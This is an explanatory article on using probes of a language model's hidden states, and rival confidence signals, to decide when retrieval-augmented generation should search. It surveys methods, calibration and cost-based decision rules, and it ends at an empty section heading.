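# Probing hidden states to predict whether a language model needs retrieval

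## The decision to search and the signals available for it

A large language model stores much factual knowledge in its weights, the numbers set during training, and can answer many questions from the weights alone, which is called closed-book answering. Many systems can also send the question to a search engine or document collection and add the highest-ranked passages to the prompt, so that the model can use them in its answer. Fetching the passages is called retrieval, and the whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Retrieval supplies facts that are too recent or too obscure to be in the weights.

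A system that can retrieve documents must decide, for each question, whether to search. Some methods read the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes the question, and predict from them whether it can answer without documents. Others use the model's output, either by asking the model how confident it is or by inspecting the probabilities of its words. Methods that use hidden states rely on the conjecture that these states carry information about what the model can answer, and that the output conveys this information badly.

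### Why not search every time

The simplest policy is to search for every question, and it often works reasonably well. But each search costs money and delays the answer, and adding the retrieved passages to the prompt takes more computation. Searching can also make the answer worse if the passages are irrelevant and the model follows them instead of correct information it learned in training.

In an early study, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) measured how often retrieval corrects a model's answers and how often it makes them wrong. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject was. With GPT-3, retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned 10% from right to wrong. The other 73% stayed right or stayed wrong. The top retrieved passage contained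 a correct answer for only 14% of the questions that retrieval made wrong, against 88% of those it corrected, so bad passages explain many of the new errors. Retrieval helped most with rare subjects, and with popular ones it often made no difference or did harm. For a smaller model, GPT-J, adding the passage almost doubled the response time.

Their remedy was to search only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they chose separately for each type of question on a development set. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best policy that treated all questions alike. But page views are a crude guide because they measure the subject's popularity rather than the model's knowledge, and many questions have no single subject to look up.

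Whether blanket retrieval helps also depends on the questions. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, found that it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.6% to 31.2% on the standard dataset SQuAD but lowered it from 63.6% to 61.0% on another, TriviaQA. (Each test had 500 questions, so the drop is 13 answers.) Retrieval can also do harm that accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't measure. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search generally improves answers to answerable questions but makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones.

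Deciding when to search is still hard for stronger models. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 describe 500 entities drawn from real chat logs. It scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it searched every time. Taking the better of the two answers for each entity would have scored 0.94, with searches for only 39% of them. Some of that gain is luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the better of two noisy answers will beat either one on average. Still, almost all of the available improvement lies in choosing when to search. When GPT-5.5 made that choice itself, it searched 32% of the time and scored 0.85, no better than without search.

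### Hidden states and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and updates that vector at each of its layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. An eighteen-layer model therefore produces 216 hidden states for a twelve-token question, and anyone using them must choose which ones to read.

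Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey what happens in each layer. An attention module moves information between token positions. A feed-forward block then transforms each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. Both add their results to the vector already there. In simplified form,

*h*(next layer) = *h*(this layer) + attention output + feed-forward output,

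so a hidden state late in the stack accumulates what the earlier layers have written at that position. Models of this kind read from left to right. The vector for the last token of a question can draw on the whole question, while the vector for its opening word can draw on nothing that follows. This is why researchers so often read the last token.

The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom mean anything by themselves. Researchers usually assume that many properties correspond to directions in the space of vectors, so that a weighted sum of the numbers measures how strongly a property is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A linear probe relies on it to compute a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the hidden state and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned in training. The probe then converts the score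 to a number between 0 and 1 by *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Some probes use a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. Training either kind of probe leaves the language model unchanged.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to find out what information each layer of a network makes available. In their networks, the categories became steadily easier to separate with depth, which they attributed to the training objective at the final layer. A property like "will answer this question correctly" may not follow this pattern, because the final layer isn't trained to display it. Finding the best layer for a retrieval probe therefore requires testing different layers on held-out questions.

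Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, give a clear example of how to build one. Their tools include calculators and code runners as well as lookups, but the recipe carries over to retrieval unchanged:

1. Make the model answer every training question without tools, and check the answers. Label each success 0 (no tool needed) and each failure 1 (tool needed).
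2. Run the model once over each question and save the hidden state of the last token. Sun and colleagues save it at every layer and join the vectors end to end.
3. Fit a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, that predicts the label from the saved vector. They used 900 examples, and the fitting took seconds on an ordinary processor.
4. Choose a threshold. When the probe's output for a new question exceeds it, call the tool.

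Probing the hidden states adds under a millisecond, because the model has to process the question before replying anyway. Sun and colleagues gave the model the probe's prediction by starting its reply with a sentence saying that it did or did not need a tool. With the threshold at 0.5, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, averaged over six open models.

Other researchers vary nearly every step. Wu and colleagues use only the final layer and a small neural network. *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a draft answer and averages the hidden states over the draft, which gives the probe more information but requires extra computation to generate the draft. The labels also need care, because the probe learns any errors in them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count a closed-book answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, while Wu and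 colleagues have a second language model judge longer answers.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) includes among the standing criticisms of probing that it is correlational: a probe can show that a hidden state contains information associated with a property, but not whether the model uses that information. This matters less for deciding when to search than for studying mechanisms, since a correlation is enough if it holds on new questions. A more practical worry is that a probe could do well on Sun and colleagues' benchmark partly by recognising the kind of task. The questions range from the capital of France to invented events that no training data could contain, and the same kinds of task appear in the probe's training and test sets. Task recognition probably does not explain all of the probes' success, because they also separated successes from failures among tasks of equal nominal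 difficulty, though less well on medium-difficulty tasks, where models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

### The rival signals

A probe is worth using only if it has an advantage over less resource-intensive ways of estimating whether the model can answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the common pattern confidence-based gating, in which the system estimates the model's confidence and searches when it falls below a threshold. These estimates can come from different sources.

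Verbalized confidence is the model's response, in words or as a percentage, when asked how sure it is. It requires only a text interface, but the raw numbers can be very inaccurate. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model for its confidence on PopQA questions and found a calibration error of 0.618, meaning that stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 62 percentage points on average. They reduced the error to 0.029 by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on separate questions, so most of the error came from the scale of the numbers. This correction cannot separate two questions with the same stated confidence.

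Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If those tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A model that puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and one that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens has 2 bits. To get one score for a whole answer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues test both the mean over its tokens and the maximum. Entropy can be high for reasons unrelated to the facts. For example, the model may split its probability between the first tokens of "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which give the same answer.

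A system can also decide whether to search by generating several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the wording, and measuring how similar they are. If the answers give several different names, the model is probably guessing. But generating the extra answers can cancel out the saving from skipping a search. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a model that has learned a common misconception will keep repeating it.

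### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers usually compare these signals by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case is normally a question the model gets wrong without retrieval. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three questions the model gets wrong, and 0.45 and 0.2 to two it gets right. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes of Sun and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96.

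AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing signals on different scales, but it doesn't indicate where to set the threshold. If every score in the example were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a system that searches when the score is above 0.5 would search for none of the questions instead of two.

Real detectors show the same split between ranking and calibration. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six methods for catching false statements by language models. The method with the second-best AUROC, 0.638, had a calibration error of 0.372, while the best-calibrated method, with an error of 0.083, ranked fourth on AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which reports on probes for unsupported statements, uses AUROC as its main measure because results at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 change when the distribution of scores shifts. Running the model at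 a different numerical precision from the one used to fit the probe can cause such a shift, and it altered the hidden states enough to lower the AUROC as well.

Ranking is nearly all that matters when a budget allows searches on a fixed share of the questions in a batch. If that share is, say, a fifth, the system can search for the fifth with the highest scores, whatever a score of 0.5 means. A system that answers questions one at a time, at a price per search, needs scores with a known meaning to determine whether each search is worth its price.

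### Three targets and a decision rule

The harder difficulty is deciding what the score should predict. Research on adaptive retrieval has at least three candidates, and often slides between them:

- the model is uncertain;
- the model's closed-book answer will be wrong;
- retrieval will make the answer better.

A model's uncertainty can easily differ from its need for retrieval. A model can be certain of an outdated fact, or waver between two answers and still pick the right one. It can also be both uncertain and wrong about a question that no available document settles, in which case a search only adds computation and may return a misleading passage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that retrieval removes some uncertainty and introduces some of its own, so it is useful only when it removes more than it adds.

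Token entropy and agreement among samples measure uncertainty more or less directly, while a probe trained by the recipe above predicts wrong answers, since its labels record those. Neither predicts retrieval gain, the improvement that documents bring. Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling the two quantities need and utility. They note that utility cannot exceed need, because a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain. In their test, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, needed help with 350 of the 500 entities, and search improved the results for 154 of those. Their probes predicted need considerably better than utility. This makes sense because need depends on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*,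 Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) set out to predict retrieval gain itself.

Gain is the right target in principle, and a short calculation shows why. Count a right answer as worth 1 and a wrong one as worth 0, and express the cost of a search, *c*, on the same scale. A cost of 0.1 means that ten searches are worth making if they yield one more right answer. Answering directly has an expected value of *p*(right without retrieval). Searching has an expected value of *p*(right with retrieval) − *c*. So the system should search when

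*p*(right with retrieval) − *p*(right without retrieval) > *c*.

Three invented questions illustrate the decision when each search carries a penalty of 0.1. The model has a fair idea of a film's release year, and documents would help slightly. It has little idea who founded a certain village, and hardly any documents mention the founder. It has equally little idea where a certain senator was born, but an easily found page gives the birthplace.

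| Question | Chance right without retrieval | Chance right with retrieval | Gain | Gain minus cost | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's release year | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.05 | No |
| Village's founder | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.05 | No |
| Senator's birthplace | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |

Only the question about the senator's birthplace justifies a search, although the closed-book chance is the same for the question about the village's founder. A score that tracks only the closed-book chance therefore cannot separate the two questions at any threshold. Over the three questions, never searching has an expected value of 1.20 and always searching 1.40. Searching whenever the closed-book chance is below one half gives 1.45, slightly less than the 1.50 from following the rule. Predicting wrong answers thus gives most of the benefit here, but it would do worse if more questions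 were like the one about the village.

A probe that predicts wrong answers would be enough if retrieval brought every question up to about the same chance of success. The decision to search would then depend only on whether the model's chance of answering correctly without retrieval fell below a threshold, and there would be no need to predict anything about the documents. Ding and colleagues make roughly this assumption, using a single estimate of accuracy after retrieval for all questions. How well it holds depends on how evenly the document collection covers what people ask.

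The decision also depends on how searches are penalized. Ding and colleagues multiply the reward by a discount γ for each search instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and search when γ × *p*(right with retrieval) is at least *p*(right without retrieval). With γ at 0.9, the question about the village's founder now qualifies for a search, since 0.9 × 0.35 is 0.315, which is above 0.30. A discount adds no penalty to a search that ends in a wrong answer, so the expected penalty is small when retrieval is unlikely to lead to a right one. Subtracting a fixed amount is closer to the situation of a company that pays for every call.

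When searching costs money, even accurate probabilities can lead to bad choices if they are probabilities of the wrong thing. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that pick from a ranked list of tools with different prices. A system can stop at the wrong point in the list even with a perfectly calibrated prediction of whether the chosen tools already suffice, because that prediction leaves out what the next tool would add for its price. The paper also proves that when prices differ, choosing by value alone can miss the best selection. The threshold for using an expensive web search should differ from the threshold for a nearly free local database.

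Most probes predict wrong answers rather than the gain from retrieval, mainly because labels for wrong answers are easier to get. *ToolGate* (2026) treats a tool call as a value-of-information problem, in which evidence is worth seeking only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and points out that a single run shows the outcome with search or without it, but not both. Labels for gain therefore require running every training question both with and without search, and they go out of date when the search engine or the document collection changes, while closed-book labels stay valid as long as the model is unchanged.

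### Who can read hidden states

Probing requires access to the model's internals. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can save its hidden states, but outside users of a closed model cannot, because the provider's interface gives them text. Wu and colleagues fitted probes for the six open models in their study, but could only observe the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The company that operates a closed model can still probe it and build the result into its own search tool.

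Moskvoretskii and colleagues divide uncertainty methods into white-box methods, which need a model's internal details, and black-box methods, which need only its output. Token entropy is a white-box method, though some commercial interfaces have offered probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Verbalized confidence and agreement among samples work with any model, and Ding and colleagues chose verbalized confidence for that reason. When a closed model's hidden states are unavailable, a partial workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's text and to probe the open model instead, as *Grounding Probes* does when it checks finished responses for unsupported statements. This method does not transfer easily to the decision to search, because the open model's hidden states reflect what it has learned, and the closed model may have learned something else.

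## Predicting a wrong answer from the question alone

A system saves the most time and computation if it decides whether to search as soon as the model has read the question. The model has not written a draft at that point, so the system has to base its decision on the model's hidden states for the question.

### An early predictor, P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt at predicting wrong answers from the question alone in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to output a probability, called P(IK) for "I know", before answering. A small added layer computed P(IK) from the hidden state of the question's last token. To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the opposite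 label, so the predictor learned to output about two-thirds.

Training P(IK) changed the weights of the whole model as well as the added layer, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The success of P(IK) therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own mistakes, but not that its hidden states contained the prediction before training.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from TriviaQA, and its probabilities matched its actual accuracy well. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing short Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. On these other tasks the probabilities were often far too low, even where the predictor ranked the questions well.

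For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predictor gave an 18% chance of a right answer. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although no training question had come with an article. In principle, a system could therefore use the same score to decide whether to search and then whether the retrieved passage is enough. However, misleading hints partly misled the predictor when Kadavath and colleagues added them to mathematics problems, so the score is not fully reliable when the added material is bad.

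They also tested whether P(IK) tracks what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of equal size trained on different text. On the questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.46, against 0.41 for the second. On those that only the second got right, the averages were 0.41 for the first and 0.48 for the second. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by 0.05 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so most of the score probably reflected something the two models had in common.

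### The difference-of-means probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models unchanged and used about the simplest linear probe there is. As in Sun and colleagues' recipe, they graded the model's closed-book answers and saved the hidden state of the last prompt token, but they read a single layer and began each prompt with three example questions and answers. The rest takes three steps:

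1. Average the saved vectors of all the questions the model got right, which gives *μ*(right), and of all those it got wrong, which gives *μ*(wrong).
2. Subtract one mean from the other to get a direction, *w* = *μ*(right) − *μ*(wrong), and take the point halfway between the means, *μ*.
3. Score the hidden state *h* of a new question by how far it lies from the midpoint along that direction:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*)·*w* / ‖*w*‖.

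The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0), its length is 2, and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 3), so its score is (0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 2 = 0.5. Questions the model gets right average +1 and those it gets wrong average −1, so 0.5 is a moderate sign that the model will answer correctly. The second number, 4, is far from the 1 in both means but doesn't affect the score, because the means don't differ in that coordinate.

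A logistic regression would adjust its weights to reduce its errors, and could learn to discount a coordinate that varies a lot for irrelevant reasons. The difference of means weights each coordinate by the gap between the two averages, however noisy that coordinate is. This loses some accuracy but limits overfitting to the training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose it to test whether a simple direction separates right from wrong answers, not to build the best possible predictor.

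They tested six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B. The main training set was TriviaQA, with 60,000 questions. Three more datasets each covered one kind of fact: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won a given Olympic event. Two others covered mathematics: a set of plain arithmetic problems, such as 531 times 955, and GSM8K. None of the datasets was multiple choice, so lucky guesses were rare.

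To pick a layer, the researchers set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tried every second or fourth layer. Early layers did poorly. The AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 44 of 64 in the DeepSeek model, and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best layer for trivia isn't always the best for other tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B on bare sums, layer 76 gave an AUROC of 0.835, while layer 32 gave 0.979.

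The probe needs few labelled examples. About 160 TriviaQA questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 matched the result from the full training set of 48,540. This is plausible because the method only estimates two averages, and most of the noise cancels after a few hundred examples. Larger models needed fewer examples. Once the hidden states are saved, fitting the probe takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

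### Against stated confidence and the text of the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. The first was verbalized confidence, which they asked each model to state before it answered. The second was a classifier that took an embedding of the question as input instead of the model's hidden states. A separate OpenAI model computes this embedding, a vector that represents the question's meaning. The classifier learned which questions each model tended to get right. Both the probe and the classifier were trained only on TriviaQA. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models and for the largest model alone.

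| Test questions | Probe, six models | Embeddings, six models | Stated confidence, six models | Probe, Llama 70B | Embeddings, Llama 70B | Stated confidence, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
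| Bare sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On the three narrow factual datasets, the probe beat both alternatives for every model, except on Olympic medals, where the embedding classifier did better for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622 to 0.586). The medals results are disappointing for anyone building a search tool, because a search engine would settle most such questions immediately, but the probe is only moderately good at finding the ones that need a search.

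Verbalized confidence was the weakest method almost everywhere, but the comparison makes the probe look slightly better than it is. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B scored almost exactly 0.5 on several datasets, which is what a model would score if it gave nearly the same percentage every time. The 70-billion-parameter model did better, and on bare sums its verbalized confidence beat its probe, 0.913 to 0.835. All six models are well behind current ones, so these figures are poor evidence of how reliable a strong model's verbalized confidence is today.

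The embedding classifier's result on TriviaQA is harder to reconcile with the idea that a probe detects what the model knows. The classifier's only information about the model is a record of past successes and failures, yet it did slightly better than the probe on average. A version built from decision trees widened the gap, averaging 0.86, though it did worse than the simpler version on all three narrow factual datasets. Evidently, much of what predicts a wrong answer to a trivia question is in the question's wording.

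In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a tiny text encoder, with 22.7 million parameters and hardly any factual knowledge, to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. It reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets. A predictor can do this without any information about what Llama has memorised. Llama may be strong in one field and weak in another, so the field of a question helps predict whether the answer will be right. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question this affects.

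When Seo and colleagues removed some of these shortcuts, the probes did worse. On ParaRel, a set of simple facts, a probe on the hidden states scored 0.888 and the tiny encoder 0.826. When training and test questions came from different fields, the probe fell to 0.703 and the encoder to 0.575. Most of the original score had come from the question, but the probe's lead over the encoder doubled from about 0.06 to 0.13, so the hidden states did contain information beyond the question. On the split data, the probability of the answer's first token did slightly better than the probe, at 0.731, but only when the prompt told the model to answer in one word.

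The tests on cities, birth years and medals apply a similar control, since the probe was trained on trivia and could not have learned patterns specific to those datasets. The probe's direction carried over to them better than an embedding classifier also trained on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states hold information about the model's own abilities that the text lacks, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. They did not report an embedding classifier trained on cities, which might have learned that questions about small towns are hard and those about large ones easy. Knowing how familiar a name is would help predict errors on all three datasets, and hidden states could well express familiarity in a form that carries over from trivia.

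### Thresholds and "I don't know"

The direction carried over to new subjects much better than the threshold did. When both came from TriviaQA, the classifier for Ministral 8B on cities had an AUROC of 0.840 but an accuracy of 0.500, no better than guessing. Training it on cities raised the accuracy to 0.774. For Llama 3.3 70B on bare sums, training on sums instead of TriviaQA raised the accuracy from 0.520 to 0.943. A company that moves its search tool to a new subject should therefore reset the threshold using some labelled questions from that subject, even if it keeps the direction.

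Some of the models occasionally replied that they did not know, though the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted these replies as wrong, with no separate label. The questions that led to these replies still lay at the far negative end of the direction, below most of the questions that the model answered incorrectly. So the direction seems to measure something like confidence, and a model declines to answer when the score is very low.

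Wrong answers can get high scores. When Mistral 7B was asked for birth years, its highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but one of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. A system that searched only when scores were low would give the wrong year for Milne. It would also search for the birth year of the actor Jim Carter, which Mistral got right with one of the lowest scores.

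### Word problems

The clearest failure in the table is GSM8K. A direction learned from trivia barely separated the problems that models solved from those they didn't, and adding training questions made no difference. The same direction did very well on plain arithmetic, so the trouble seems to come more from multi-step reasoning than from numbers. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same split between arithmetic and GSM8K three years earlier. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetical correctness may be distinct inside the model, but their own arithmetic results fit that explanation badly.

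The prompts made those steps harder because each example showed a word problem followed directly by its answer, with no working. The models had to do all the calculation internally, and they solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. Their hidden states still contained some information about whether the model would answer correctly, and probes trained on GSM8K itself classified about 66% of the problems correctly.

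Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, where they let models write out their reasoning and trained probes directly on mathematics. They fitted a logistic regression for each combination of layer and token position, using the last few prompt tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.778 on GSM8K and 0.827 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

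Two classifiers that saw only the text served as baselines for these results. One used the number of words in the problem, and the other used TF-IDF, which describes a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are common in it and rare elsewhere. On GSM8K the word count scored 0.62 and TF-IDF 0.537, far below the probe. On MATH they scored 0.70 and 0.760, so the text alone was much more predictive there. There is a similar gap between probe and baseline in programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length. However, length and word choice are weak controls, and a good text embedding would have been harder to beat.

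Lugoloobi and colleagues also directly separated a problem's general difficulty from its difficulty for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from an American school competition, each with a difficulty rating based on how students had done. Probes recovered the students' difficulty from the hidden states very well, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. The model's own success rate is what matters for deciding whether to search, but probes recovered it less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. The probe for that rate still predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did.

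Longer reasoning may weaken the signal. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the average AUROC over three sets of problems fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Much of that drop comes from one set with only 30 test problems. The model solved nearly all of them at high effort, so the AUROC there depended on one or two failures. On MATH the AUROC stayed at about 0.85, but on the school competition, which had 2,975 test problems, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69. A decline makes sense because a probe on the question cannot predict everything that happens over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

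Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one probe per model to predict each model's chance of solving a problem, then chose the model with the highest predicted chance minus a penalty for its price. On MATH, this matched the best single model's accuracy of 92% and cost about 70% less. Deciding whether to search is the same kind of choice, with retrieval in place of the expensive model.

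### Is there one direction for being right?

If a single direction encoded whether an answer will be right, a probe trained on any dataset should find it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on each of their datasets and compared the angles between them. Most of the directions from the smaller datasets were close to perpendicular to one another. The directions from the cities and birth years datasets were an exception, and they also lay closer to the direction from TriviaQA.

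Nearly perpendicular directions can still share a component. For example, if hidden states had three numbers and the first tracked confidence, one dataset might yield the direction (1, 3, 0) and another (1, 0, 3), because each direction also reflects a feature specific to its dataset's questions. Their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only 1/10, even though both have the same confidence component. A varied dataset such as TriviaQA would average out many of the question-specific features, which would explain why its direction worked best on other datasets.

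Research on related signals also provides evidence against a single direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that directions separating true statements from false ones appeared in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that simple changes to the instructions altered them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a probe for a model's check on its own answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.934 when trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another and tested on trivia, but only 0.587 when the tasks were swapped, a difference that is hard to explain if both tasks share one direction.

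A single direction may also miss some of what transfers between datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested a probe that judged proposed answers true or false using only the leading dimensions of a small model's 2,304-dimensional hidden states. A few dozen dimensions preserved most of its performance on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, performance held up with 256 dimensions, dropped sharply below that, and vanished at 16.

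Factual questions therefore seem to share a component that a probe can learn from varied trivia, and reasoning tasks need their own probes. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026), which studies medical and reading-comprehension questions, cites research with a similar finding, that transfer is stronger within families of tasks than between them. The failure on GSM8K is less of a concern for retrieval, since documents seldom help with math word problems. Multi-hop questions are a greater concern because they need both facts and reasoning.

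### Deciding from the first layer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, tried to decide whether to retrieve using only the network's first layer. They average that layer's vectors over all the question's tokens and feed the average to a small neural network that outputs "search" or "don't search". To make the training labels, they have the language model answer each question with and without documents, and mark the question for retrieval if the documents improved the answer. The classifier is therefore meant to predict whether retrieval will help, not just whether the model would answer wrongly without it.

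The table shows their results with Llama 2 7B.

| Policy | PopQA: right answers | PopQA: questions searched | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 24.6% | 0% | 47.3% | 0% |
| Always search | 29.6% | 100% | 62.3% | 100% |
| Ask the model whether to search | 29.2% | 95% | 62.3% | 99% |
| Search if the subject is unpopular | 32.0% | 70% | not applicable | not applicable |
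| First-layer classifier | 33.1% | 58% | 62.7% | 92% |
| Search exactly when the closed-book answer is wrong | 37.6% | 75% | 68.6% | 53% |

On PopQA the classifier performed best of the practical policies, and it searched less often than the others that use search. Skipping a search can prevent an error. With search, the model gave the occupation of the politician Peter W. Barca as "actor" after retrieving a passage about a play based on the work of Calderón de la Barca. The classifier skipped the search, and the model answered correctly. On TriviaQA the method helped very little. It searched for 92% of the questions and got only three more answers right out of 900 than searching every time.

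The last row is a best case that no real system can reach, because it requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong. Llama 2 got about 75% of the PopQA questions wrong without documents, and searching for all of those raised its accuracy by only 13 points. Retrieval could therefore correct 13 questions in 100, but the classifier triggered a search for 58. At least 45 of those searches could not have turned a wrong answer into a right one, so whatever its labels recorded, the classifier was far from selecting only the questions that retrieval would fix.

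Extracting the first-layer vectors took 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 0.39 seconds for asking the model whether it needed to search. Using layers deeper than the first hardly improved accuracy on PopQA, which was 38.5% with the raw token vectors that enter the network, 41.0% with the first layer, 41.1% with the tenth and 40.9% with the last.

This appears to conflict with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' finding that early layers do poorly, but the two methods use different hidden states. After one layer, the last token of a prompt could have received information from the rest of the question only once, whereas an average over all the tokens includes the subject's name directly. The measures also differ, and final accuracy changes much less than AUROC when the choice of questions improves a little.

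A signal this early can hold only certain kinds of information. Huang and colleagues plotted the vectors of PopQA questions about film directors and found that, from the first layer on, questions with names common in the training text were separated from questions with rare ones. The average must also make the type of question easy to recognise, because PopQA builds all its questions from 16 templates, such as "Who is the father of" followed by a name. Mallen and colleagues had used both popularity and question type when they set a separate page-view threshold for each type. The classifier probably learned much the same rule from the vectors, without page views, and slightly improved on it.

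The first layer comes before nearly all of the feed-forward blocks that supply stored facts and the middle layers, where other researchers have looked for signs that a model recognises a name. Suppose two composers are equally obscure, and the model has learned the birthplace of one but not the other. A first-layer classifier would probably score questions about the two birthplaces nearly the same, so the system would search for both or neither.

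## How a model registers that it knows a name

A language model's hidden state at the last token of a name reflects whether the model can recall facts about that person or thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this signal to individual features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe, and tested whether changing these features changed the models' answers.

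### Sparse autoencoders

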